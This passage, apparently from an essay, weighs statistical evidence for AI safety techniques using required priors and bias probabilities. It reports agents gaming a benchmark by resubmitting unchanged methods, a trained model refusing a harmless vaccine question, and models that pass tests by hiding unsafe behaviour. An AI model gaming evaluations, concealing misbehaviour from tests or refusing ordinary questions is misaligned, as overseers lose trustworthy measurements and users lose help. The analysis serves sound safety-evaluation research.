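Correcting for 150 attempts accounts for luck, but not for methods that learn the peculiarities of a benchmark. Chen and colleagues measured this problem by letting agents improve their scores on one benchmark at a time. One team working on prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark. On two benchmarks that the team had not used for scoring, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made results on the second worse. Three other teams each worked on a different benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Their winning methods also did well on their own benchmarks, but the average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero.

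These four searches give a rough estimate of u for a broad claim based on one benchmark. In all four, the winner had little or no general effect but produced a gain the researchers could have reported. Four out of four gives a 95% Wilson interval for u from 0.51 to 1. Even at the lower end, a reader would need a prior of about 0.91 to reduce the risk that the claim is false to 5%, regardless of the gain's size or p-value.

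The case for a low u is much stronger in the main experiment, because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. The top method on each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in a graph, but a simple test needs only their directions. If the methods had no effect, the probability of all ten results going in the same direction would be 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The required prior for the claim that such searches usually find a method that carries over to unseen benchmarks is therefore at least 0.39 for a 5% false positive risk and 0.77 for a 1% risk.

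The same calculation applies to losses in general ability. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, and they say the winners largely preserved it. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, all ten winners scored lower than the untrained models, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these drops was individually significant, because a test with 200 prompts can detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Ten drops out of ten again give a p-value of about 0.002. That value is somewhat too small, since several winners started from the same model and are compared with the same baseline score, but the results still favor damage over no damage. A company working out its acceptable risk should count this loss as a drawback of using the method.

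Another source of bias is that Claude models did nearly everything. They proposed the methods, checked the code, invented the scenarios and judged the conversations. This could lead to the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. Chen and colleagues reply that their benchmarks were fixed in advance, so a persuasive argument couldn't make a bad method look good. This is a good answer for the benchmarks but a weaker one for Petri, where one Claude model both held and judged the conversations.

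A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts won, though one reached the top three.

#### Comparing the agents with people

The paper also reports that the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour for which people submitted ideas. This is weak evidence that the agents' ideas are better, because they had far more of them. Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 ideas and could not revise them after seeing results. If the two groups' ideas were equally good on average, the best of the agents' 150 or so ideas for each kind of misbehaviour would beat the best of four or five human ideas about 97% of the time, and would do so on all seven kinds about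 82% of the time. The result is thus at most 1/0.82, or 1.2, times as probable if the agents' ideas are better. A reader would have to be at least 94% sure that they are better beforehand to be 95% sure afterwards. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as a sign that agents can produce promising methods in numbers that people can't match, which the result does support, and don't claim that the agents' ideas are better.

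To accept the deception result with a 5% risk of being wrong, a reader must already believe that the chosen method had about an even chance of working and that a useless method would do this well in the audit at most one time in 20. If a useless method could do this well one time in five, the prior probability that the chosen method works has to be 0.79.

### A printed p-value that needs doubling

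*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports exact p-values for its main comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these preferences and scores the first model's responses. The first model can learn to produce bad responses that the reward model overrates, so developers often retrain the reward model on fresh responses during training.

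Gauthier and colleagues argue that this retraining can make matters worse. The reward model learns from data produced by the model being trained, so that model influences its own future scores, which ordinary training doesn't account for. The result can be *alignment collapse*, in which the model exploits an error in the reward model and the data it then generates reinforce the error. Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimization*, adds a correction to each response's score, negative if the reward model overrates the response and positive if it underrates it.

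Calculating the correction requires people's true preferences. The "relaxed" version takes them from an oracle, here a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B that stands in for human judges. The "lookahead" version estimates the reward model's error from how much its predictions changed in the last round of retraining. Only the lookahead version would be practical without an oracle to consult about every possible response.

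The researchers trained three more copies of Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds each, one with each of the two versions and one with standard RLHF. The three models then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Another AI model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers in pairs without being told which model had written each answer.

| Comparison with standard RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Printed p-value (one-sided) | Two-sided p-value | Required prior, 5% risk | Required prior, 1% risk |
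|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 440 | 256 | 121 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 4 in a billion | 2 in 100 million |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The printed p-values are *one-sided*, meaning that they count only results in favour of the new method. A two-sided test is more suitable here, because a correction that overrides the reward model's choices could easily make training worse, and a one-sided test is legitimate only if nobody would take a result in that direction seriously. The two-sided test doubles the lookahead p-value from 0.029 to 0.058, which is not significant at the 5% level. A reader who is certain that the correction can't do harm may use 0.029, but still needs a prior of 0.84.

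The scepticism limit leads to the same conclusion. With ties excluded, the lookahead version's odds of winning were 1.20 (95% interval just under 1.00 to 1.45). Because the interval includes 1, no limit exists. The relaxed version's odds were 1.72 (1.47 to 2.01), which gives a limit of 1.05. That corresponds to winning about 51% of untied comparisons, so almost any belief that the method helps would satisfy it.

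#### Only one training run

The researchers trained each version only once, with the same random seed, so all these figures describe three particular models. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The p-value for the relaxed version would rise to about 0.0002 and its required prior to 0.08. For the lookahead version, the p-value would be 0.23 and the required prior 0.95, so the result would provide almost no evidence.

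It is also unclear how many settings the researchers tried. The size of the correction depends on a coefficient, which they set at 10 for the relaxed version and 350 for lookahead. If 350 was the best of five values they tried on the same questions, the p-value adjusted for five attempts is 0.26 and the required prior is again 0.95. With the same adjustment, the relaxed version would require a prior of only about 2 in 100 million.

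Bias is a bigger worry for the relaxed version because its comparison with standard RLHF is not entirely fair. In every round, the model being trained generated eight candidate responses. The relaxed version queried the oracle about all eight before choosing one, whereas standard RLHF queried it only after choosing, to retrain the reward model. Some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from anticipating the effects of retraining. The oracle also gives higher scores to text that is more probable under the original Llama model, so the correction may simply keep the new model closer to the original. A fairer control would have queried the oracle equally often but used its scores in a simpler way.

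The judge's instructions to penalize confident false statements could add another bias. In examples the researchers selected, the relaxed model often declined to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently alter DNA, the standard model correctly replied that none do, while the relaxed model said it couldn't provide information. Declining is sometimes better than making something up, but declining more often doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. A u of 0.2 therefore seems more suitable than 0.05 for the claim that foresight makes a model more truthful. Using 0.2 raises the required prior for the relaxed version from 4 in a billion to 0.79. Bias makes little difference for the lookahead version because chance already explains its result well. Its required prior is 0.90 with a u of 0.05 and 0.91 with a u of 0.2.

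#### Does the theory supply the missing prior?

Unlike many safety papers, this one gives a detailed reason to expect its technique to work. In a small simulation with a known correct answer, run with five random seeds, standard training drifted away from that answer and the relaxed correction prevented the drift. In the language-model experiment, the lookahead estimate had the same sign as the reward model's true error about 93% of the time.

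Both findings support the theory, but the simulation also suggests when the technique may be unnecessary. Standard training worked much better in the simulation with a larger reward model, and it also approached the correct answer when the researchers kept all the earlier training data. In the language-model experiment, they trained only the final layer of the reward model, which probably made collapse more likely. A developer with a large, fully trainable reward model has less reason to expect the same benefit. The relaxed version's results also add little to the credibility of the lookahead version, which lost to it by 446 to 232 in a direct comparison.

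To accept the lookahead result at a 5% false positive risk, a reader must already be about 90% sure that the correction works.

### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

An oversight technique may leave the models unchanged. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined why a team of AI agents may behave less safely than one agent working alone, even when all of them are the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The other was to write a program that recommends news articles, many of them false.

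Both tasks set two goals that no program could meet together, so the agents had to decide how to balance safety against cost. The sepsis software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but treatment cost $4,000 and too many patients had sepsis. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, a team scored about 59 points lower than a single agent on the sepsis task.

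Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap. In the most successful, the manager named one programmer as *safety lead*, responsible for the whole system and free to change anybody's code, and also wrote a document setting out what the system had to do to be safe. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

The paper shows the significance of its average gains with stars instead of p-values or standard errors. On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone raised the score by 26.4 points (p below 0.01), and the two measures together raised it by 31.8 points (p below 0.001). Because a star gives only a range for the p-value, the required prior for the safety lead could be from 0.26 to 0.70 at a 5% risk, and from 0.65 to 0.93 at a 1% risk. For the two measures together, it is at most 0.26 at a 5% risk and at most 0.65 at a 1% risk.

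#### Thirty groups but only five models

The p-values behind the significance stars may be too small. The researchers clustered the standard errors by the 30 pairings of five models with six team designs, but each measure appears in only five of those groups, and the method needs many groups. An appendix gives the average gain for every model, so readers can run a simpler test that counts each model as one observation. The model is also the right unit for a company that wants to know whether the measures would help with its next model.

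| Gain in safety score, in points | Safety lead, sepsis | Lead and document, sepsis | Safety lead, news | Lead and document, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 78.9 | 84.2 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 23.1 | 29.0 | 7.0 | 15.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 37.6 | 36.1 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.1 | −0.2 | 11.7 |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.6 | 10.9 | −5.6 | 10.4 |
| Average | 31.0 | 35.9 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
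| p-value (t-test on five models) | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| Required prior, 5% risk | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Required prior, 1% risk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The largest gains come with the weakest evidence. On the sepsis task, the effect was enormous for Mythos Preview and small or absent for Opus 4.1, so five models give a poor idea of what a sixth would do. The gains on the news task were much smaller but more consistent. The scepticism limits show the same contrast. For the two measures together, the limit on the news task is about 6 points, against an observed 9. On the sepsis task it is larger than the whole 100-point scale, so no earlier evidence could satisfy it. (Both limits are rough, as always with a t-test.)

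The narrower claim that the safety lead raised Mythos Preview's score on the sepsis task is much easier to accept. The gain was 78.9 points. With about 27 runs in each arm and a typical spread of 27 points between runs, the standard error is only about 7 points. Chance can't explain the gain for this model on this task, so the required prior depends entirely on u.

#### One success among 16 designs

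The researchers tried 16 changes to the basic team, including group chats, three forms of code review and several stronger versions of the safety instructions. If a reader treats the combination as the best of 16 on the sepsis task, the p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.016 and the required prior from 0.26 to 0.77. A better way to allow for the search is to use the sepsis task to choose a design and the news task to test it. The combination's p-value of 0.017 on the news task then needs no correction, and the required prior is 0.78.

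The safety lead alone fails this second test. Its average gain on the news task was 2.6 points in the simple calculation and 1.5 in the paper's, and neither is significant. The safety document alone had a gain of 5.3 points on that task in the paper's analysis (p below 0.01), but the test on five models gives a p-value of 0.16. The evidence is therefore stronger for using both measures together than for using either one alone.

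The study has some good protection against bias. Most of its scores come from comparing the software's decisions with known answers, without an AI judge. To control for the wording of the instructions, the researchers told every programmer in one design that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This did not reliably help, so the benefit of a safety lead can't come just from mentioning safety more often.

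The safety scores are still easy to raise in undesirable ways. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, but at four times the target cost. Srinivasan and colleagues think the safety document works largely by making the agents more cautious. That counts as success if the goal is for teams to put safety ahead of cost, but not if it is for them to write better software. On the news task, a program could improve its score by recommending fewer than 50 articles, because missing articles counted as harmless. The researchers excluded lists of 35 or fewer articles but kept those with 36 to 49. The required prior for the news result rises from 0.78 to 0.81 if u is 0.05, and to 0.87 if u is 0.2.

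A prior could come from research on people, who are often less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Srinivasan and colleagues cite this work and find a similar pattern in their agents. Teams tested the finished software less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix the problems they found. These differences statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task, but the corresponding effects on the news task weren't significant. This analysis helps explain the gain, but it comes from the same runs, so using it to raise the prior would count the evidence twice. A third task, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, is more useful. A similar "ethics lead" improved the proposals of Opus 4.1 teams, though an AI judge scored them.

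A reader may want to conclude, with a 5% risk of being wrong, that a safety lead and a safety document would make teams of AI agents running a new model safer. To do so, the reader must already be about 80 to 90% sure of it from experience with other human or AI teams.

### The four claims side by side

The p-values below account for different sources of chance variation. The ThinkSafe and foresighted optimization tests allow for the choice of prompts, the deception audit test allows for differences between conversations, and the agent-team test allows for differences between models. The agent-team result looks weak partly because its test is more demanding. Allowing for differences between models would probably weaken the other results too, though ThinkSafe's similar gains on two models count in its favor.

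The claims with tiny p-values already have the lowest required prior that u allows. The lookahead and agent-team claims would benefit from more data, but it must come from new training runs and new models. At a 1% risk and a u of 0.2, the required prior is at least 0.95 in every row, so none of these results would justify removing another safeguard unless the company could show that the probability of bias was much lower than 0.2.

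| Claim | p-value | Required prior, 5% risk | Required prior, 1% risk | Scepticism limit | 5% risk, corrected for attempts | 5% risk, u = 0.05 | 5% risk, u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe reduces harmful answers (StrongReject) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 in a trillion | 11 in a trillion | 8% cut in odds | 2 in a billion (if 1,000 attempts) | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| A method found by AI agents reduces deception | 0.00003 | 0.014 | 0.07 | 0.45 points out of 10 | 0.014 (audit not used to choose) | 0.49 | 0.79 |
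| Foresighted optimization improves truthfulness, relaxed version | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 4 in a billion | 2 in 100 million | 51% of untied comparisons | 2 in 100 million (if 5 attempts) | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| The same, lookahead version | 0.057 | 0.89 | 0.98 | None | 0.95 (if 5 attempts) | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| A safety lead and document make agent teams safer (news task) | 0.017 | 0.78 | 0.95 | About 6 points out of 100 | 0.78 (design chosen on sepsis task) | 0.81 | 0.87 |

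## Whether a claim can be judged when the priors are disputed

Believing the ThinkSafe result at a 5% risk of error requires a prior of at least 0.49 if the bias probability is 0.05, and at least 0.79 if it is 0.2. Competent safety researchers could easily disagree about whether either prior is reasonable. Reversing Bayes' theorem resolves some of these disagreements, but in others it only shows what people disagree about.

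### Three readers and three results

Suppose three readers put a technique's chance of working at 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7, and each will accept a false positive risk of up to 5%. The table shows the risk each would face after three possible results, assuming no bias. The p-values are calculated from the required priors using the −e × p × ln p formula.

| p-value | Required prior | Risk for reader with prior 0.05 | Risk for reader with prior 0.3 | Risk for reader with prior 0.7 |
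|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.002 | 0.4 | 40% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 80% | 33% | 8% |

When the required prior is 0.02, all three readers accept the result, although one of them started out 14 times as confident as another. When it is 0.8, they all find the evidence too weak. They disagree only when it is 0.4, and even then the middle reader is close to accepting. A second, independent study with a p-value of about 0.005 could convince the most sceptical reader too.

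The best argument for the method is that readers can reach a common verdict without sharing a prior. Cox (2006) holds that when an analysis is meant to inform public discussion, its priors should rest on reported evidence and people should roughly agree on their values. The three readers are far from agreement, but their priors only need to fall on the same side of the required one. Even when they disagree, they have less to argue about, because a record showing that somewhere between 10% and 30% of comparable techniques work would be enough to reject a result that requires a prior of 0.4, wherever in that range the true figure lies.

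The required priors are lower bounds, so readers' agreement to reject a claim is more secure than their agreement to accept it. For example, the most sceptical reader's 2% risk could be too low.

### Choosing a prior to suit the conclusion

When the required prior is 0.4, a developer who wants to sell the technique can say that 0.45 had always seemed about right, and a critic can say the same of 0.35, because both know from the calculation which number they need. Held and colleagues report that O'Hagan and Forster call reversing Bayes' theorem "cheating" because it lets people pick whatever prior produces the conclusion they want.

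Cox replies that changing a prior after seeing the data is not inconsistent in itself. If researchers expected an effect to be negative and it turns out to be clearly positive, they may have been unlucky, the data may be contaminated, or the prior may have rested on a misconception. If they recheck the theory behind the prior and find a mistake in the algebra, Cox thinks they are almost obliged to change the prior, even though they would never have looked without the surprising data. He also sees the danger that people can make almost any surprising effect seem plausible afterwards, and compares this to choosing which effects to test after seeing the results, which non-Bayesian statisticians have to guard against too.

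Senn takes a stricter view, which Mayo quotes in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015). He argues that if any possible result would make a person want to change their prior, the prior was wrong from the start, even if the actual result gives them no reason to change it. In a comment on the post, he adds that a prior works like data already collected, which no statistical procedure lets people change. Someone who keeps a prior only because the results happened to agree with it will be overconfident, because the calculation treats it as a prior they would have kept whatever the results. But Senn also says that calculating a prior from a posterior is mathematically no worse than the usual direction. So his objection is to revising a prior, and a reader can calculate a required prior without revising one.

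Cox seems right that a reader may correct a real mistake, and Senn's point suggests how to tell a correction from an excuse. A developer who raises a prior from 0.3 to 0.45 should be able to name a fact that would have justified the change even if the study had failed. An overlooked earlier trial would qualify, but not a theory of why the technique works that was invented after it worked.

Readers can avoid most of the problem by using Good's device of imaginary results before the study. The three readers would need p-values no higher than about 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 respectively, by the −e × p × ln p formula. If they write these thresholds down in advance, none can change theirs later without the others noticing. Setting a threshold in advance is harder for a published paper, because most people first think about a technique when they read that it worked.

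Matthews uses a different safeguard, which he calls *fair-minded challenge*. The sceptic has to allow for an effect of some size, and the data determine the width of the sceptic's range, so neither side can choose it to suit itself. Matthews concludes that the standard criticisms of choosing a prior no longer arise.

The data fix the scepticism limit, which in the running example is a 47% cut in the odds of harm, but somebody must still decide whether existing knowledge supports a cut that large. Matthews allows evidence from broadly similar phenomena and from expert opinion, so an advocate can cite the three most successful techniques of the past year and a critic can cite the average one. Under his safeguard, they have to argue about which techniques are comparable, and they can look for evidence on that.

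### Disagreement about bias

So far the readers have disagreed only about whether the technique works, but they may also disagree about the bias probability, u. The next table adds bias to the result that convinced every reader (p = 0.00004).

| Bias probability u | Required prior | Risk for reader with prior 0.05 | Risk for reader with prior 0.3 | Risk for reader with prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
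| 0 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 49% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 79% | 32% | 8% |

With u at 0.05, only the most optimistic reader still accepts the result, and with u at 0.2 nobody does. A larger study would barely change the last two rows. However strong the evidence against chance, the most sceptical reader can't accept the result at a 5% risk of being wrong unless u is below about 0.003. The limit is about 0.02 for the middle reader and 0.12 for the most optimistic.

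For large AI evaluations, disagreement about u therefore often matters more than disagreement about the prior. Two readers who both start with a prior of 0.3 will reach opposite conclusions if one puts u at 0.002 and the other at 0.2, because the first faces a risk of 0.7% and the second a risk of 32%.

Leaving u out doesn't avoid the problem. Mayo (2025) argues that Bayes factor tests can strongly support a claim even when researchers have done little to rule out its flaws, because these tests depend only on the probability of the data under two hypotheses and so ignore biased selection. Adding u answers part of her criticism, because it accounts for the chance that the procedure would have produced a gain anyway. But she could fairly reply that u replaces a question about how well the researchers tested the claim with another number that people have to guess.

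Cox discusses a similar problem, in which a systematic error shifts every measurement and its size can't be estimated from the data. He thinks it is usually more instructive to try a grid of plausible values and see where the conclusion changes than to elicit a probability distribution for the error from experts. The table does this for u. From it, a developer and a critic can see that they need to find out whether u is nearer 0.05 or 0.2, and that rerunning the same test on more prompts won't help.

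A critic can abuse u as easily as an advocate can abuse the prior, since a value of 0.5 is enough to dismiss almost any new technique. It seems reasonable to expect anyone who proposes a high value to name the fault they suspect. For example, someone can check in an afternoon whether the automated grader passes polite refusals that contain harmful instructions. The general complaint that AI evaluations are unreliable may also be true, but it applies equally to every technique and gives the researchers nothing to fix.

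### A ceiling of one-half

Colquhoun proposes limiting the dispute with a rule that nobody may assume a prior above 0.5 without hard evidence. He suggests that papers print the false positive risk at this prior next to the p-value. He calls it the *minimum false positive risk* because any lower prior gives a higher risk. Of the three results in the first table, the rule would allow the two that require priors of 0.02 and 0.4 and block the one that requires 0.8.

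The rule stops a developer from claiming to have been 80% sure all along. It doesn't correct priors that are too low, and it may allow priors that are too high for new ideas, because the software companies with good records found that 8% to 33% of their ideas worked. Colquhoun concedes that the minimum false positive risk is safe to use only for plausible hypotheses. For p = 0.001, his method gives a false positive risk of 1% at a prior of 0.5 and 8% at a prior of 0.1.

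Whether the 0.5 prior is reasonable also depends on the exact claim. "This technique reduces harm" and "this technique at least halves harm" can't both have a prior of 0.5 unless a smaller reduction is impossible. A developer who is allowed to choose the wording can get a prior of 0.5 for an ambitious claim that should have a much lower one.

To use the rule, people must also agree on what counts as hard evidence and on the size of u. ThinkSafe's required prior is just under the ceiling when u is 0.05 but far above it when u is 0.2. Colquhoun designed the rule for a single unbiased experiment, where this difficulty doesn't arise.

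### Results that make their own case

Anyone who calls a result *intrinsically credible* is in effect treating the technique as fairly promising from the start, even though the result qualifies on its p-value alone, with no stated prior. Colquhoun calculates that a p-value of 0.013, Matthews's threshold, requires a prior of 0.61 for a 5% false positive risk. He thinks this is close enough to his own ceiling of 0.5 that the two approaches give similar answers for plausible hypotheses. For a technique with a prior of 0.1, however, the same likelihood ratio gives a false positive risk of about 43%. Held's stricter threshold of 0.0056 still requires a prior of 0.60 for a 5% risk, by the −e × p × ln p formula.

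The test also doesn't account for bias, so Mrs Stewart's card guesses would pass it easily. Intrinsic credibility is a useful sign that a small study's result doesn't depend on luck, but nearly every gain reported from a large AI evaluation will have it.

### Convincing a reasonable adversary

Spiegelhalter prefers to use several priors. He borrows the term *community of priors* from Kass and Greenhouse, who used it in 1989 for the range of viewpoints that people should consider when interpreting evidence. A community might include a prior based on past data, one elicited from experts, a sceptical one and an enthusiastic one. A result should persuade the person least inclined to accept it, who is the sceptic when the result is good and the enthusiast when it is bad. He writes that a trial can stop when "we have convinced a reasonable adversary that they are wrong".

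The committee that monitored two British trials of a new radiotherapy schedule worked this way. Doctors who took part were keen on the schedule, while many who declined were doubtful. In 1993 the lung cancer trial showed a death rate 37% lower than under standard treatment, with p = 0.001. A sceptical prior shrank the reduction to 27%, and the committee let the trial continue. By 1996 the raw estimate had fallen to 24%, but the sceptical estimate was still 19%, about the benefit doctors were by then asking for. To remain unconvinced, a sceptic would have had to believe beforehand that the schedule was very unlikely to change the death rate by more than about 14%. Spiegelhalter considered that too sceptical to be reasonable. The trial in head and neck cancer found almost no benefit, and Spiegelhalter judged the results enough to convince a reasonable enthusiast that the schedule wasn't worth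 using.

He also explains how to set the sceptic's and the enthusiast's priors. The sceptic's bell curve is centred on zero and gives a 5% chance that the effect is as large as the one the study was designed to detect. The enthusiast's curve is centred on that effect and gives a 5% chance that the treatment does harm. If the researchers in the running example had designed their study to detect the odds ratio of 2.04 they found, the two would reach these conclusions.

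| Data | Sceptic's odds ratio (95% interval) | Enthusiast's odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate prompts per model | 1.66 (1.05 to 2.62) | 2.04 (1.29 to 3.23) |
| 50 prompts, 20 responses each, ρ = 0.1 | 1.39 (0.74 to 2.59) | 2.04 (1.09 to 3.82) |

With 1,000 separate prompts, both intervals exclude 1, so both characters conclude that the technique helps, but with 50 prompts only the enthusiast does. A reader can see, without siding with either of them, that the 50-prompt study is too weak to settle their disagreement.

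The recipe has a loophole, because researchers can make the sceptic easier to persuade by promising a bigger effect. If they had planned to detect a smaller fall, from 4% to 3%, the sceptic's curve would be less than half as wide, and the interval for 1,000 prompts would run from 0.92 to 1.67. Medical trial protocols include the planned effect, but few AI safety papers report one.

Someone must also decide who belongs to the community. Kass and Greenhouse say that the sceptic need not hold any actual person's beliefs. This is convenient but leaves "reasonable" undefined. A person who puts a lump of probability on zero effect, or who suspects the grader, may reject a result that Spiegelhalter's sceptic accepts. The community approach still seems the best of the three proposals for disputed safety claims, because it keeps the disagreement visible and shows how much evidence would end it. It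 would be better if it used a range of values for u as well as for the effect.

### Whether a technique works and whether alignment is hard

Some disputes about priors are really about how hard *alignment* is, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Researchers disagree widely about this. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, once drew a scale of difficulty from trivial to impossible, with building the steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving the mathematical problem P versus NP as the steps in between.

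Optimists have placed the difficulty of alignment between that of steam-engine safety and the Apollo program, with perhaps 10 to 20% of the work done. They expect progress to come from adding one layer of precautions after another, as in most safety engineering. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think that handing alignment research over to AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken assurances that a model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on such corrections, because the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous model.

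Neither view implies much about whether a given technique lowers a given rate. Chen and colleagues reported that a method found by AI agents lowered a small model's deception score. Bowkis and colleagues could fully accept that result. They list optimising against alignment metrics among the jobs that agents can do early on, and they worry about what people conclude from the metrics. A pessimist may expect a measured gain more confidently than an optimist, since one pessimistic complaint is that AI systems are good at satisfying whatever measure people give them. An optimist who expects safety to come from many small layers may doubt that any single layer could cut the odds of harm by 47%.

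Suppose an optimist gives a technique a 60% chance of lowering the measured rate and, if it does, an 80% chance that users will be safer. A pessimist's figures are 70% and 20%. The chance that the technique lowers the rate and makes users safer is 48% for the optimist and 14% for the pessimist, even though the pessimist thought the paper's result more likely. If they argue only about "whether it works", they may not notice that they roughly agree about the experiment.

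The general outlook matters directly when a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Navaie even says that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, an openly unsafe model passes 20% of the time, and an unsafe model that hides its behaviour always passes. The table shows what two readers should believe after a pass.

| Belief about the model | Optimist before | Optimist after | Pessimist before | Pessimist after |
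|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 70% | 89% | 30% | 35% |
| Openly unsafe | 27% | 7% | 20% | 5% |
| Unsafe but hiding it | 3% | 4% | 50% | 61% |

Navaie is right that the pass makes hidden misbehaviour more likely for both readers, but it also makes safety more likely, because the test mostly rules out open misbehaviour. Passing a test that caught all open misbehaviour, with the other pass rates unchanged, would leave the optimist about 96% sure that the model is safe and the pessimist only about 36% sure. More tests of the same kind can't make them agree, since safe models and models that hide misbehaviour pass at nearly the same rate.

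Comparisons with a control are less exposed to this problem, unless the technique makes the model better at recognising tests. A pessimist has reason to think safety training often does this, and so to choose a higher u. Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, bear on whether it does, unlike opinions about whether alignment resembles the Apollo programme.

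### The burden of proof

Navaie also argues that safety claims should face a stricter standard than other claims about AI. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1% could include an irreversible catastrophe. He points to commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He doesn't propose that number for AI, because AI lacks the long failure records needed to calculate it. Instead, he argues that the worse and harder to reverse the possible harm is, the stronger the evidence should be, and that every safety claim should be "scrutinised as though it were false".

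This is sound advice on how to test a claim, but it would be useless as a prior, because somebody who gives a technique no chance of working can never learn that it works. A reader should use the harm a mistake would do to set the acceptable false positive risk, not the prior, since that harm has no bearing on whether the technique works. Lowering the prior as well would count the same danger twice.

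Bias makes a stricter risk limit hard to meet. Reaching a risk of 0.1% from a prior of 0.5 requires a bias u of at most 0.001. Showing that u is this low would take tests of about 3,000 dummy techniques without a single false gain. A single type of experiment is therefore unlikely to be enough for decisions with very high stakes, which supports Navaie's call for independent checks and attacks by outside teams.

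The usual reply is that rejecting useful techniques also does harm. Colquhoun notes that any attempt to reduce false positives will produce more false negatives. The example of the thousand imagined techniques, of which 100 work, illustrates this trade-off.

| Significance threshold | Working techniques accepted | Useless techniques accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 45 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 4 or 5 |
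| 0.0005 | 25 | fewer than 1 |

Tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 removes about 40 useless techniques but loses 30 that work. That is worthwhile if adopting a useless technique does at least three-quarters as much harm as adopting a working one does good. Tightening it again to 0.0005 removes only about four more useless techniques and loses another 25 that work, which is worthwhile only if a useless technique does at least about six times as much harm as a working one does good. Larger studies would lose fewer working techniques, but a laboratory with a fixed budget can't run all of its studies at ten times the size.

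How strong the evidence must be depends largely on what the company will do if it rejects the technique. Navaie's comparison with aviation assumes that an aircraft stays on the ground until its makers have shown that it is safe. If a company would likewise hold back its model, rejecting a doubtful technique delays the release and costs money but exposes nobody to the model. If it would release the model anyway, without the technique, a strict standard of proof leaves users with less protection. In that case, a technique that is cheap, has no serious side effects and replaces no other safeguard may be worth adopting even if the false positive risk is 50% or more. A company should need far better evidence to cite the same technique as its reason for releasing a dangerous model.
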